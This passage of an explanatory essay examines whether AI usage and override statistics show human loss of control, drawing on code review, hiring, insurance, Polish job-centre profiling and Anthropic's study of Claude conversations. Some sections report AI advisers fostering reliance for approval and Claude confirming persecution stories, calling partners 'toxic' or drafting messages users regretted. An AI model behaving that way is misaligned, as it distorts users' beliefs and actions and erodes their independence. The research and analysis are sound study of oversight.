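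*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in a much larger set of merged pull requests. People reviewed those with traces of AI less often, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but the gap vanished when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few prolific people rather than from AI itself. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request, with or without AI involvement. "Fleet operators", presumably developers who run many agents at once, had the lowest review rates. Their rate was about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

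Studies of open-source projects seem to disagree about how much AI-written code gets checked. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by a human working with AI had no review or comment from anybody else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four out of five coding agents drew more comments on average than human ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review, whether a human or AI wrote it.

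Some of this disagreement may come from how changes are counted. Suppose nine projects each merge ten reviewed changes and a tenth merges 910 that nobody has reviewed. Then 91% of all changes went unreviewed, but the typical project reviewed everything. Both figures are correct, and somebody worried about the tenth project would want the 91% figure.

Skipping review can also be a sensible use of authority. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* looked separately at projects that merge some changes without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes, which suggests that people were choosing where to focus their attention. If so, they were exercising more control than they would by glancing at every change.

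### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Suppose three insurance offices each handle 1,000 claims with the help of an AI system, and staff override it on 20 of them. In each case, somebody could report the override rate and say it proved something about human control.

| Office | Claims the AI gets wrong | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Override rate | Errors that get through |
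|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Hill | 100 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 80 |
| Valley | 100 | 0 | 20 | 2% | 120 |

In the Harbour office, the AI is usually right and the staff catch every mistake. Staff in the Hill office miss four out of five. Staff in the Valley office miss all 100 of the AI's errors and add 20 of their own by overriding correct outputs, so the office would do better if they never overrode the AI. Their manager might still cite those 20 overrides as evidence of independent judgement. To fill in the middle columns, someone has to find out which outputs were wrong, for instance by planting errors.

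Staff who miss errors may lack time, as the reviewers at the company in He and colleagues' study probably did. They may lack information, like a Cigna doctor who never opened the file. Or they may lack the knowledge to recognise the error, which extra time would not give them. The participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment had no countdown and still followed most of the wrong answers.

People may also notice an error and let it pass because overriding the AI could mean filling in an extra form, talking to a supervisor, or taking the blame if the override turns out badly. Albright's judges appear to have responded to the risk of blame. Clerks in Polish job centres, who rarely changed the category that software gave an unemployed person, may have faced several of these burdens. An employer could raise the override rate in such a workplace by abolishing the form, without changing the AI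 or training the staff.

A falling rate is just as hard to interpret. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) offers a theory of how people stop checking. In this theory, a run of good answers makes checking seem like wasted effort, though a bad error may bring it back. When many people respond this way at once, shared standards decline, because everyone benefits if somebody checks but only the checker does the work, so each person is tempted to leave it to others. Hila thinks institutional norms can prevent this by committing people to check. The paper has no data, but code review fits the pattern quite well, since a developer gains from getting a change merged quickly and the whole company suffers from a fault that nobody noticed.

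High override rates are not reliable evidence of good supervision either. The American judges often departed from their risk scores, so they had not handed their authority to software, but their departures may not have benefited anyone.

### Whether required oversight controls anything

Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend it. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, as the European Union's data protection law does. Some state that officials must keep their discretion. Others call for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that officials can overrule the software, understand how it works and weigh other information.

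Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. Restrictions on solely automated decisions encourage rubber-stamping, because even a nominal human role exempts a decision from them. He finds that officials with real discretion tend to overrule accurate advice and follow inaccurate advice. London police, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explaining how the software works can lead people to trust it when it is wrong.

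Green's second argument is that these policies can let an agency adopt software that would otherwise look too unreliable or unfair to use, because people believe that a human will catch the errors. When the software fails, the caseworker who signed off takes the blame rather than the managers who bought it. Developers of risk scores have pointed to overrides as proof that their products do not replace human judgement. Green replies that if software needs many overrides to be safe, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

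Green gives the example of Eric Loomis, a defendant whose sentencing judge had seen a risk score. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to use such scores as long as judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and that if scores do change some sentences, the court can't justify those by saying they would have been the same anyway.

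This is a powerful criticism of oversight rules, but it is mainly about whether decisions are good, not whether humans control them. The London police accepted the machine's errors, which suggests that they had lost some control. The judges who detained people against a recommendation of release had plenty of control and, in Green's view, used it badly. A government might reasonably limit their discretion for that reason, but doing so would move authority away from the judges.

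*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) comes closest to a reply. It treats oversight as workable if the overseer meets four conditions. They need causal power (an available action that would avert the harm), epistemic access (knowing when to act and which action will help), self-control (which someone too exhausted to act as they intend lacks) and fitting intentions (wanting to prevent the harm). On this view, Green's evidence shows how often institutions put people in positions where they cannot succeed.

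The conditions are useful for diagnosis. Cigna's doctors had causal power because they could have refused a denial, but they could hardly have known which denials to refuse. The Kentucky judges had causal power and at least some information, but their fear of blame may have competed with the aims of the law. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) particularly stresses motivation, arguing that overseers also have to stay willing to do the job attentively. Shaw and Nave's third experiment gives this some support, because payment and feedback together more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected.

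Even so, a list of conditions does not show that any real office meets them, and some would take a lot of staff time. Cigna's doctors would have needed about 25,000 hours to spend five minutes on each of those 300,000 claims. Before a government agency could use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, Green would require it to publish evidence that its staff can oversee the system and make better decisions with it, and then to win public approval. He wants agencies to keep human oversight but to show that it works before anyone relies on it. A rule that only requires a signature does not make them show this.

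## How AI shapes decisions before anyone has the final say

Someone who reads every file before signing it can still choose only among the files that reach her, and she has to follow rules that other people may have written. She can therefore keep signing files but lose authority if another person or an AI system controls what she sees, or if somebody changes the rules.

### Keeping matters off the agenda

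Around 1960, American political scientists disagreed about how to find out who holds power in a city. Pluralists studied contested decisions and recorded whose proposals won. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method overlooks matters that never come up for decision. They argued that people also exercise power when they confine public debate to issues that cannot hurt them.

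Their example is a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. He may fear that he will seem disloyal, expect nobody to support him, or believe that the college's procedures would stall his proposal indefinitely anyway. The minutes would show no dispute, and a researcher who counted votes would conclude that nobody had lost.

Bachrach and Baratz recommended studying the values and procedures that favour some issues over others, and who benefits from them, before studying the decisions themselves. This is good advice for anyone reading AI logs, because the logs may not show what Moon and Boudreaux call AI agenda control. An investment committee that rejects 30% of an AI's proposals can look independent regardless of which options the AI left out.

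Critics replied that researchers cannot observe a decision nobody made. Software sometimes makes this criticism easier to answer, because a program that rejects job applicants usually leaves a list of those it rejected. The criticism is harder to answer when an AI system drafts a set of options, since nobody has a list of the options it could have included.

### Passing on conclusions without the evidence

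James March and Herbert Simon described a related problem in *Organizations* (1958). They used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws conclusions from a body of evidence and passes on only the conclusions. The recipient can check whether the conclusions are consistent with each other and with what she already knows, but otherwise she has to trust whoever drew them. People who absorb uncertainty for others therefore gain influence, whatever their rank.

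At the building-supplies wholesaler, Claude might find three late payments in a customer's accounts without being able to tell whether the customer was short of cash or disputing an invoice. It writes "moderate risk, limit of $35,000". The finance director cannot tell from that line that the rating rests on a guess about why the payments were late. If the note had mentioned the guess, he could have phoned the customer. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a bare conclusion makes it harder for the superior to inform himself, because he would have to go back to the accounts.

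The credit manager's own one-line summaries have the same effect, and no large firm could work if every level passed all its evidence to the next. AI can also reduce the problem. The director could ask Claude which payments mattered most and then look at them himself. His questions would add conversations to the usage log, so in this case usage would rise as he gained control.

### A shortlist of ten

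A hiring manager has 1,000 applicants for one job. An AI system shortlists ten, and she interviews each of them carefully before picking one. How much of the decision she still controls depends on how closely the shortlist matches the ten she would have ranked highest if she had unlimited time to assess all 1,000 herself.

| Shortlist | Chance that it includes her first choice | Average rank of her best remaining candidate |
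|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to her ranking | 1% | 91st |
| Five of her top ten, at random, and five others | 50% | About 2nd |
| Her top ten | 100% | 1st |

In every row of the log, the AI scored 1,000 applications and forwarded ten, and a human chose one. The log contains no overrides because the AI never recommended one of the ten for the human to accept or reject. Calling this a human decision is correct for the hire, but the AI made 990 of the 999 rejections.

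Even in the first row, the manager has not necessarily lost authority. She may have written the AI's criteria, and she may be able to change them or ask for the other 990 applications. If she used to read only the first 50 CVs in a randomly ordered pile, her first choice was among them only 5% of the time. The AI may also be better than she is at spotting good employees, in which case a shortlist that ignores her ranking could benefit the firm while reducing her control.

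Some researchers already treat screening as a separate arrangement. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a survey experiment with about 1,900 participants, describes some employers where AI makes suggestions and others where AI screens applicants first. A human makes the final decision in both cases, but when AI screens first, she may never learn about the applicant she would have preferred.

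Experiments with real job openings suggest that AI reports on candidates can change who reaches the final stage. In *Better Together* (2025), an AI system interviewed candidates and wrote reports on their skills. Some recruiters chose a shortlist from CVs and CV scores alone, while others also read the reports. Those who read the reports chose candidates with weaker CV scores but stronger skills, as assessed by the AI. In the experiment that added AI interviews to a regular hiring process, the hiring managers did not know which recruiters had seen the reports. The managers kept the final say over each candidate they met, but the reports had helped determine which candidates reached them.

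### Job interviews by AI

The largest test of AI's influence at an early stage of hiring comes from a recruitment firm in the Philippines. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications for customer service jobs from March to June 2025 to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills, and a human recruiter decided whether to make an offer.

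The main comparison covers the 13,557 applications assigned to a human interviewer and the 40,103 assigned to the AI:

| Share of all applications in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applicants, recruiters made about 97 offers after AI interviews and 87 after human ones, an increase of 12%. This is a net figure, so it does not show how many applicants' results changed. Ten applicants might have gained an offer, or 40 might have gained one while 30 others lost one.

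*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that human recruiters retained the authority to evaluate and hire. They kept their formal authority and seem to have kept much of their real authority too. They had the transcript, the recording and the test results rather than a bare verdict from the AI. They also gave less weight to interview scores and more to the language test when the AI did the interview than when they did it themselves.

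Still, whoever conducts an interview shapes the evidence. The median AI-led interview covered nine of 14 possible topics, compared with five for human interviewers. Human recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the job, compared with about 7% for the AI. But another 12% of the AI's interviews failed because the applicant refused to talk to an AI or the system broke down, so some people may have missed out for reasons no recruiter chose.

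Recruiters did not foresee the effect on their own decisions. In a survey after the experiment, only 15% of the firm's recruiters expected the AI's interviews to lead to more offers, while 36% expected fewer. Recruiters were told to apply the same criteria to everyone, but the greater weight on the language test also changed the firm's hiring standards in practice. Jabarian and Henkel describe no decision to change them.

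The experiment cannot show that all of this was due to AI. Recruiters judged the applicants they interviewed, but when the AI conducted the interview, a recruiter who had not taken part judged the applicant. Some of the difference may come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which a firm could do with two humans. Recruiters also knew which interviews the AI had conducted. Jabarian disclosed that he took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study. The revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports no decline in the productivity of those hired, so recruiters do not seem to have made the extra offers by accepting worse candidates.

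*Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a Chicago Booth article about the study, describes it as an evaluation of "machine screening". This could mislead a reader about who decides. The AI gathered the information, and recruiters still chose whom to hire.

### How Poland profiled the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups. It was a simple points system rather than AI in the modern sense, so it is easier to see who controlled it.

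Before the reform, job centre staff largely decided who got a place in programmes such as training or subsidised work. The law gave priority to groups that made up about 90% of the unemployed, but in 2011 fewer than 13% took part in a programme, so staff had to choose among many people entitled to priority. Local governments ran the job centres, and the labour ministry could not simply tell them whom to choose.

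Under the new system, a clerk completed a 24-question form for each client. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, including age, gender and education. The clerk chose the other 16 from fixed lists during an interview. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the German research institute HIIG, notes that one question, about the client's main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 possible answers.

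The software scored answers, or combinations of answers, from zero to eight points, with more points for people it treated as harder to employ. It added the points into two totals, one for the client's "distance from the labour market" and one for their "readiness" to enter or return to it. It then multiplied the totals by fixed weights, compared the result with cut-offs and recommended a profile. The clerk could accept the profile or choose another, but had to justify a change.

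| Profile | Help available | Obligations | Share of the unemployed, according to HIIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Job placement, plus selected other services if justified | Not the main target of the new obligations | 2% |
| II | The widest range, including training, counselling and subsidised work | Had to cooperate or lose all entitlements | 65% |
| III | No regular programmes, only special ones that were hardly available | No duty to look for work | 33% |

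According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, people in the third profile lost access to most programmes and could not appeal.

Clerks seldom changed a profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics showing that they did so in just under 1% of cases, and later research put the figure below 4%. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

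These figures miss some of the clerks' influence, even though they seem to show that the software had taken over. Clerks sometimes chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted, or the one the client hoped for. If a clerk picked a different "main obstacle" from the list of 22 to get profile II, and the software recommended it, the log would record that the clerk agreed with the software. AlgorithmWatch concludes that the system never became the centralised sorting machine its creators had wanted, because job centres used it in different ways.

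### Who wrote the formula

The ministry had much more influence over the system than the low override rate suggests. The statute required only that help suit each person's needs. A ministerial regulation listed 15 factors without setting how much each should count. The system's questions, points and cut-offs determined that weighting, and officials had drafted most of them before parliament passed the law.

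Ministry officials and staff from eight job centres agreed on the questions and initial points through discussion, without statistical analysis. A statistician later adjusted the formula so that it put 20% of the unemployed in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. These targets came from a view of how to divide limited money, not a study of what unemployed people needed. Neither parliament nor the public knew about them.

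In 2015, after the law took effect, the ministry changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. It estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. As the table shows, the formula did not meet either target exactly, perhaps because its designers had adjusted it using results from a pilot at only 24 job centres.

Even the lists of answers contained policy choices. One question was about what clients could do to improve their chances of finding work. The possible answers included working without a contract, although Polish labour law requires a written one. Under the ministry's handbook, every answer except being unwilling to do anything counted as a sign of a good attitude. A clerk who thought a client was right to refuse illegal work could record a different answer, but could not change how many points that answer earned.

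*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* explains that officials presented the system as a way to standardise assessments across the country. The ministry later reported that the system had greatly reduced differences in how staff made decisions. This conflicts somewhat with AlgorithmWatch's account, but both may be partly right. Clerks could influence a profile by choosing different answers, but only within a scheme that the ministry had designed and could change.

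Profiling moved authority mostly from clerks to ministry officials. Some authority also moved away from parliament, because the ministry used the formula to settle matters that the law had left open. The eight job centres that helped to draft the questionnaire gained a say over how hundreds of others would assess their clients. A count of scored clients would have shown only that software took part in every profiling decision, and readers could easily have concluded that humans had handed their authority to an algorithm.

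Staff also had to use the software whether or not they thought it helped. According to AlgorithmWatch, 44% of job centres told the government that profiling was useless in their daily work. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) gives the same percentage for staff rather than job centres. Either way, compulsory use is poor evidence that people found the output convincing.

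Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the profiling system before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not a minister, had to specify what personal data the system could use. The government abolished profiling the following year. If the ministry had used an AI model too complex for its officials to explain, they might have found the profiles harder to control, and some real authority could have passed to whoever built the model.

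### Technologies that move authority in opposite directions

The Polish software moved decisions towards the centre, but other software can move them away from it. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, tested this in manufacturing firms. Their theory is that firms compare how hard it is to give local staff the knowledge they need to decide with how hard it is for those staff to ask someone higher up.

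The plant manager should make a type of decision herself if learning to handle it costs less per year than asking headquarters every time it comes up. If learning to judge when to replace machines costs $2,000 a year, the question comes up ten times a year, and each call to headquarters costs $300, the firm saves $1,000 a year by letting her decide.

Cheaper communication favours making decisions centrally. If better communications cut the cost of each call to $100, asking would cost $1,000 a year, so headquarters should make the decision. New software can also make information cheaper, which favours local decisions. If it puts the relevant figures on the plant manager's screen and cuts the cost of learning to $500, the decision should return to her.

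In 2006, Bloom and colleagues measured authority through phone interviews with plant managers at firms with 50 to 5,000 employees. Interviewers asked how much a manager could invest without approval from headquarters. They asked who really decided on hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, introducing a product, and sales and marketing, and scored each of these three from one (headquarters made all the decisions) to five (the plant manager did). They also asked whether workers or managers set the pace of work and divided up the tasks.

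To reduce bias, the interviewers scored managers' answers without telling the managers and without knowing how well each firm was performing. The researchers then matched about 1,000 firms in the United States and seven European countries with separate data on the technology they used.

Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which combines data on areas such as orders, stocks and finance. They had less autonomy in firms with an intranet, a private network connecting a firm's sites. When the analysis included both technologies, each difference was about 0.19 standard deviations, in opposite directions. Plant managers in a firm that adopted both would therefore be expected to have roughly as much autonomy as those in a similar firm that adopted neither, although a count of new technologies would rise by two.

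The number of computers per employee, the measure closest to a usage count, had no clear relationship with the plant manager's autonomy. Bloom and colleagues expected this, because the same computer can either give a manager the facts she needs to make a decision or send those facts to headquarters.

Factory workers were more likely to control both the pace of work and the division of tasks if their firm used computer-assisted design and manufacturing software. Plant managers in those firms also supervised more people directly, as the theory predicts when workers need less help. Intranets seemed to reduce workers' autonomy, but the estimate was too imprecise to establish this.

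Firms that already trusted their plant managers might have been more likely to buy ERP. To address this, Bloom and colleagues used distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the largest ERP supplier, has its headquarters. Firms further away were less likely to have ERP, and distance should not otherwise affect how much authority their plant managers hold. For intranets, they used differences between countries in the price of data lines, which matters most to industries that rely heavily on those lines.

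Both methods supported the original results but gave much larger estimates of the effects, and Bloom and colleagues concede that the instruments are weaker than they would like. The evidence is therefore stronger on the direction of the effects than on their size. It also covers only manufacturers in 2006, and the plant managers who supplied it may have overstated their own importance.

The study did not cover modern AI, which can make it easier both to get information and to communicate. If Claude helps the wholesaler's credit manager understand difficult accounts, the firm might let her set limits of up to $50,000 alone instead of $25,000. If Claude instead sends the finance director a clear summary of every request, he might lower her limit to $10,000 and decide the rest himself. The number of conversations could be the same in both cases, but authority would move from one person to the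 other, and the change would appear in the firm's signing rules.

### One rule and a million conversations

In Poland, clerks changed the profiles of fewer than 40 in every 1,000 clients. The ministry expected its new target to affect more than 100 in every 1,000. One adjustment to the formula could therefore affect more people than all the clerks' overrides, without changing how often anyone used the software.

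The same thing could happen with a modern AI system. An insurer's staff might consult Claude about a million different claims in a year, and Claude might change the outcome of 1% of them, or 10,000 claims. A senior manager might then ask Claude to draft a stricter standard of proof for water damage. If the insurer applies the new standard to 500,000 claims and it changes the outcome of 4%, that one conversation will have changed 20,000 outcomes, twice as many as the other million conversations combined.

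Even then, Claude's influence depends on how the insurer's board used the draft. If the board adopted Claude's standard without reading it, the draft settled 20,000 outcomes. The log would be the same if the board had already chosen the standard and only wanted help with the wording, though Claude would then have settled none of them.

The people a rule affects may not appear in usage data. The insurer's customers did not have to open a chat window, and unemployed Poles answered a clerk's questions while the clerk used the software. Asking either group whether they used AI would not reveal how the system affected them. A survey of organisations would do little better in the Polish case, because it could count hundreds of job centres as separate users without recording that the ministry controlled the formula for all of them.

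Rule changes can be easier to investigate than thousands of small acts of deference, because they are often documented. The Polish ministry initially kept its scoring rules secret, saying that people would manipulate their answers. The digital rights group Panoptykon won access to the rules in court and published them. As the ministry had feared, some unemployed people used the rules to influence their profiles, which gave them a little control over a decision they had no right to appeal.

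## When handing over decisions is disempowerment

A driver who follows his phone's directions at every turn hands over hundreds of small decisions a week, but few people would call him disempowered. An unemployed Pole whom the ministry's formula put in the third profile lost access to most job programmes, could not appeal, and had never agreed to any of it. Inferring disempowerment from AI usage requires assuming that humans no longer control what the AI's output settles, and that losing this control is disempowerment. Testing these premises requires a way to distinguish the driver's situation from the unemployed Pole's.

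Four criteria seem promising for judging whether handing over a decision disempowers people: whether they can take the decision back, whether they know what they handed over, whether the results match their values, and whether they could still do without the help. Useful test cases are satellite navigation, a trusted doctor and an official who decides disability claims. Suppose an AI system summarises each 300-page file for the official and recommends an outcome. After five years of signing decisions this way, she can no longer tell from a file whether the recommendation is right.

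| | Satellite navigation | Trusted doctor | Benefits officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can they take it back? | Yes, at any junction | Yes, by refusing treatment or changing doctor | On paper |
| Do they know what they handed over? | Roughly | Yes, if the doctor explains the options | She does in part, but claimants may not |
| Do the results match their values? | Usually | Usually | She cannot tell |
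| Could they do without it? | Yes, with a map and some delay | Only with another doctor | No |

### Taking a decision back

For questions of power, being able to change who decides matters more than being able to undo a particular decision. For example, a patient who cannot undo an amputation can still choose a different surgeon next time.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* applies a similar standard to humanity as a whole. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. This standard makes sense for permanent disempowerment, but a temporary loss of power can still be serious. Someone who spends a year in prison lacks power for that year, even though the release date is certain.

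People can also lose the ability to take decisions back as they keep using an assistant. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* points out that "free to ignore it" describes a single exchange, not a long relationship. In its example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so he stops checking, and a year later he cannot work out the route alone. His goals have not changed, but he has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

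The paper models this with a number ε, the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly each message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.10 and δ is 0.02, someone who starts with no reliance follows the advice about 60% of the time after ten rounds and levels off at 83%. If the adviser stops building reliance after those ten rounds, the rate takes about 34 more rounds to fall from 60% to 30%.

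In this model, an adviser rewarded in each round for the person's approval may benefit from building reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the adviser's best strategy builds reliance in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round sessions. The paper calls its equation a caricature, and these numbers are not estimates for any real chatbot. Still, the example shows why testing someone's independence on the first day may reveal little about how independent they will be on the hundredth day.

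### Knowledge and values

The driver knows that his phone picks the route, but he may not know whether it sends some drivers down slower roads to ease congestion. If it does, he has handed over a choice between his own time and other people's, along with the work of calculating a route. Similarly, a doctor who explains three treatments and their risks leaves the patient with more of the decision than one who only tells the patient what will happen.

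People seem to distinguish handing over work from handing over authority. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that participants judged separately how much of the work an AI should do and where authority over consequential decisions should remain. So someone who is happy for an AI to prepare a tax return may not have agreed to let it decide which deductions to claim.

Knowledge alone does not restore control, however. The benefits officer may know exactly how little she understands the files, which gives her a reason to complain but does not help her judge the next claim.

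Results that match people's values are a good reason to delegate. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) cites the economist Wouter Dessein's finding that delegation is efficient only when the delegate's preferences are close enough to the delegator's. But people can get good results and still have no power if those results depend on someone else's goodwill. A servant with a kind master may get everything he wants, but the master could change his mind. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls freedom from this kind of dependence non-domination. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* builds on his idea by measuring a person's power as what they can still guarantee for themselves whatever the adviser says.

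The values criterion also works differently for an official, who is supposed to apply the law rather than her own preferences. An AI system that matched the benefits officer's prejudices would satisfy her while wronging the claimants.

### Doing without the help

People have to rely on others for some things, such as heart surgery, so the test for disempowerment can't be whether they can do everything themselves. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) suggests a standard by comparing delegation to AI with representative democracy. Citizens can leave lawmaking to representatives and keep their collective agency as long as they can understand, criticise and replace them. Likewise, not everybody has to be an expert in AI, but some people must be able to build the systems, others to interpret them, those affected to challenge them, and institutions to revise them.

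The trusted doctor meets this standard if the patient can get a second opinion and go elsewhere. Whether the benefits officer's situation meets it depends on who else can check the files. If an appeal tribunal still reads disputed files from the beginning, the state has kept an ability that she has lost. If it relies on the same AI summaries, claimants may have nobody left who can check those summaries.

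The four criteria do not deserve equal weight. Values show whether delegation has served people so far, and knowledge helps them notice when it stops doing so. But their power depends mainly on whether they, or institutions that answer to them, can realistically correct, replace or stop whatever they delegated to. This standard depends on the stakes. If the navigation system fails, a driver may be late for dinner, but an ambulance service whose crews can no longer find an address without it has a serious problem.

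### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* is the largest attempt so far to find disempowerment in usage records. Two of its four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They examined 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from December 12 to 19, 2025.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead her about whether endangered species live there. It could press her into putting economic needs above wildlife when that isn't really her view. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates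 her position, and she might send it because she is short of time.

Under this definition, deference is not disempowering in itself, because someone who defers to an expert may still have accurate beliefs and act on her own values. Losing a skill is disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. The researchers' example of a loss that doesn't count is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The definition is therefore close to the values criterion and largely leaves out whether people could do without the help.

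A transcript rarely shows a person's deeper values or what they did afterwards. The researchers therefore rated disempowerment potential, meaning how easily a conversation could lead to disempowerment. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their own health. Even an excellent doctor has the potential to disempower a patient, but whether she does depends on how she acts.

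One Claude model removed largely irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

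| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Each kind of severe disempowerment potential appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. If no conversation had more than one kind, about one in 700 had one. Even low rates can affect many people. The researchers estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

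About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Yet software development came up in roughly 40% of all conversations. Someone who used task shares to decide where to look for disempowerment would start with the wrong topic.

In the worst conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, called users' partners "toxic", or wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word. Users usually asked for this help and rarely pushed back.

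The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners or relatives, soon regretted it, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to go back and tell Claude.

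### Rising rates and high approval

To study changes over time, the researchers used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase.

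Part of the rise could still come from changes in which conversations people choose to rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have worrying potential, and 500 others are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model halves those complaints, the share with worrying potential rises from 5% to 6.7% (50 out of 750), although their number has not changed. The researchers could not separate this explanation from others, such as people becoming more willing to discuss their problems with Claude.

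Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential at above-average rates for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was lower when users appeared to have acted on Claude's output, partly because the researchers looked for expressions of regret when identifying these cases. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they thought Claude had told them the truth.

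Companies often train chatbots with a preference model, which scores possible answers partly by what people like. The researchers tested one on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering answers. Training a chatbot to give answers people like may therefore do little to prevent disempowering ones.

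### What single transcripts cannot show

The researchers looked at each conversation separately. Someone who asks Claude whether to accept a job offer might appear to be getting ordinary advice. If she has asked it to make every important decision for the past year, the pattern is more worrying, but it would show up only across many transcripts.

Disempowerment is even harder to measure in institutions. If the benefits officer used Claude.ai to summarise her files, the first model might remove her conversations because they look technical. Even if her conversations were rated, they would not show whether the tribunal could check her decision or whether the claimant knew he could appeal.

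Under the study's definition, someone can also lose all influence over society without being situationally disempowered. A citizen could understand what was happening, judge it by her own values and vote accordingly, even though her vote no longer affected what the government did. The researchers acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. The low rates they found are therefore somewhat reassuring about individual conversations with Claude, but they are not evidence that institutions remain under human control.

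### What users say about their own control

Many heavy users do not feel that they are losing control. In June 2026, Anthropic published a survey of about 9,700 Claude users that linked their answers to samples of their sessions. People who more often handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about how AI would affect their work over the next year. This held for all six aspects the survey covered: pay, job security, finding a new job, meaning, autonomy and human interaction. The difference was largest for pay and finding a new job.

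Overall, 68% said they learned more with AI, and heavier delegators were about as likely to say so as everyone else. A majority (57%) felt that AI had made their skills more valuable, and those who delegated more were more likely to feel this way.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally experience delegation as a loss. However, enthusiasts may delegate more. Anthropic found much the same relationship after accounting for how long people had used Claude, but that is a rough measure of enthusiasm. The sample was also unusual. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% of the linked sample were women. Anthropic left out people with fewer than five sessions in the period, which would exclude most of those who had tried Claude and given up.

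The survey also asked about people's expectations, but these can be correct without showing who makes the decisions. The credit manager at the building-supplies wholesaler might rightly expect a pay rise because Claude helps her handle twice as many accounts, even if she now accepts nearly every credit limit it proposes. Anthropic concedes that its data do not rule out skill erosion, since people may feel they are learning while some of their abilities decline.

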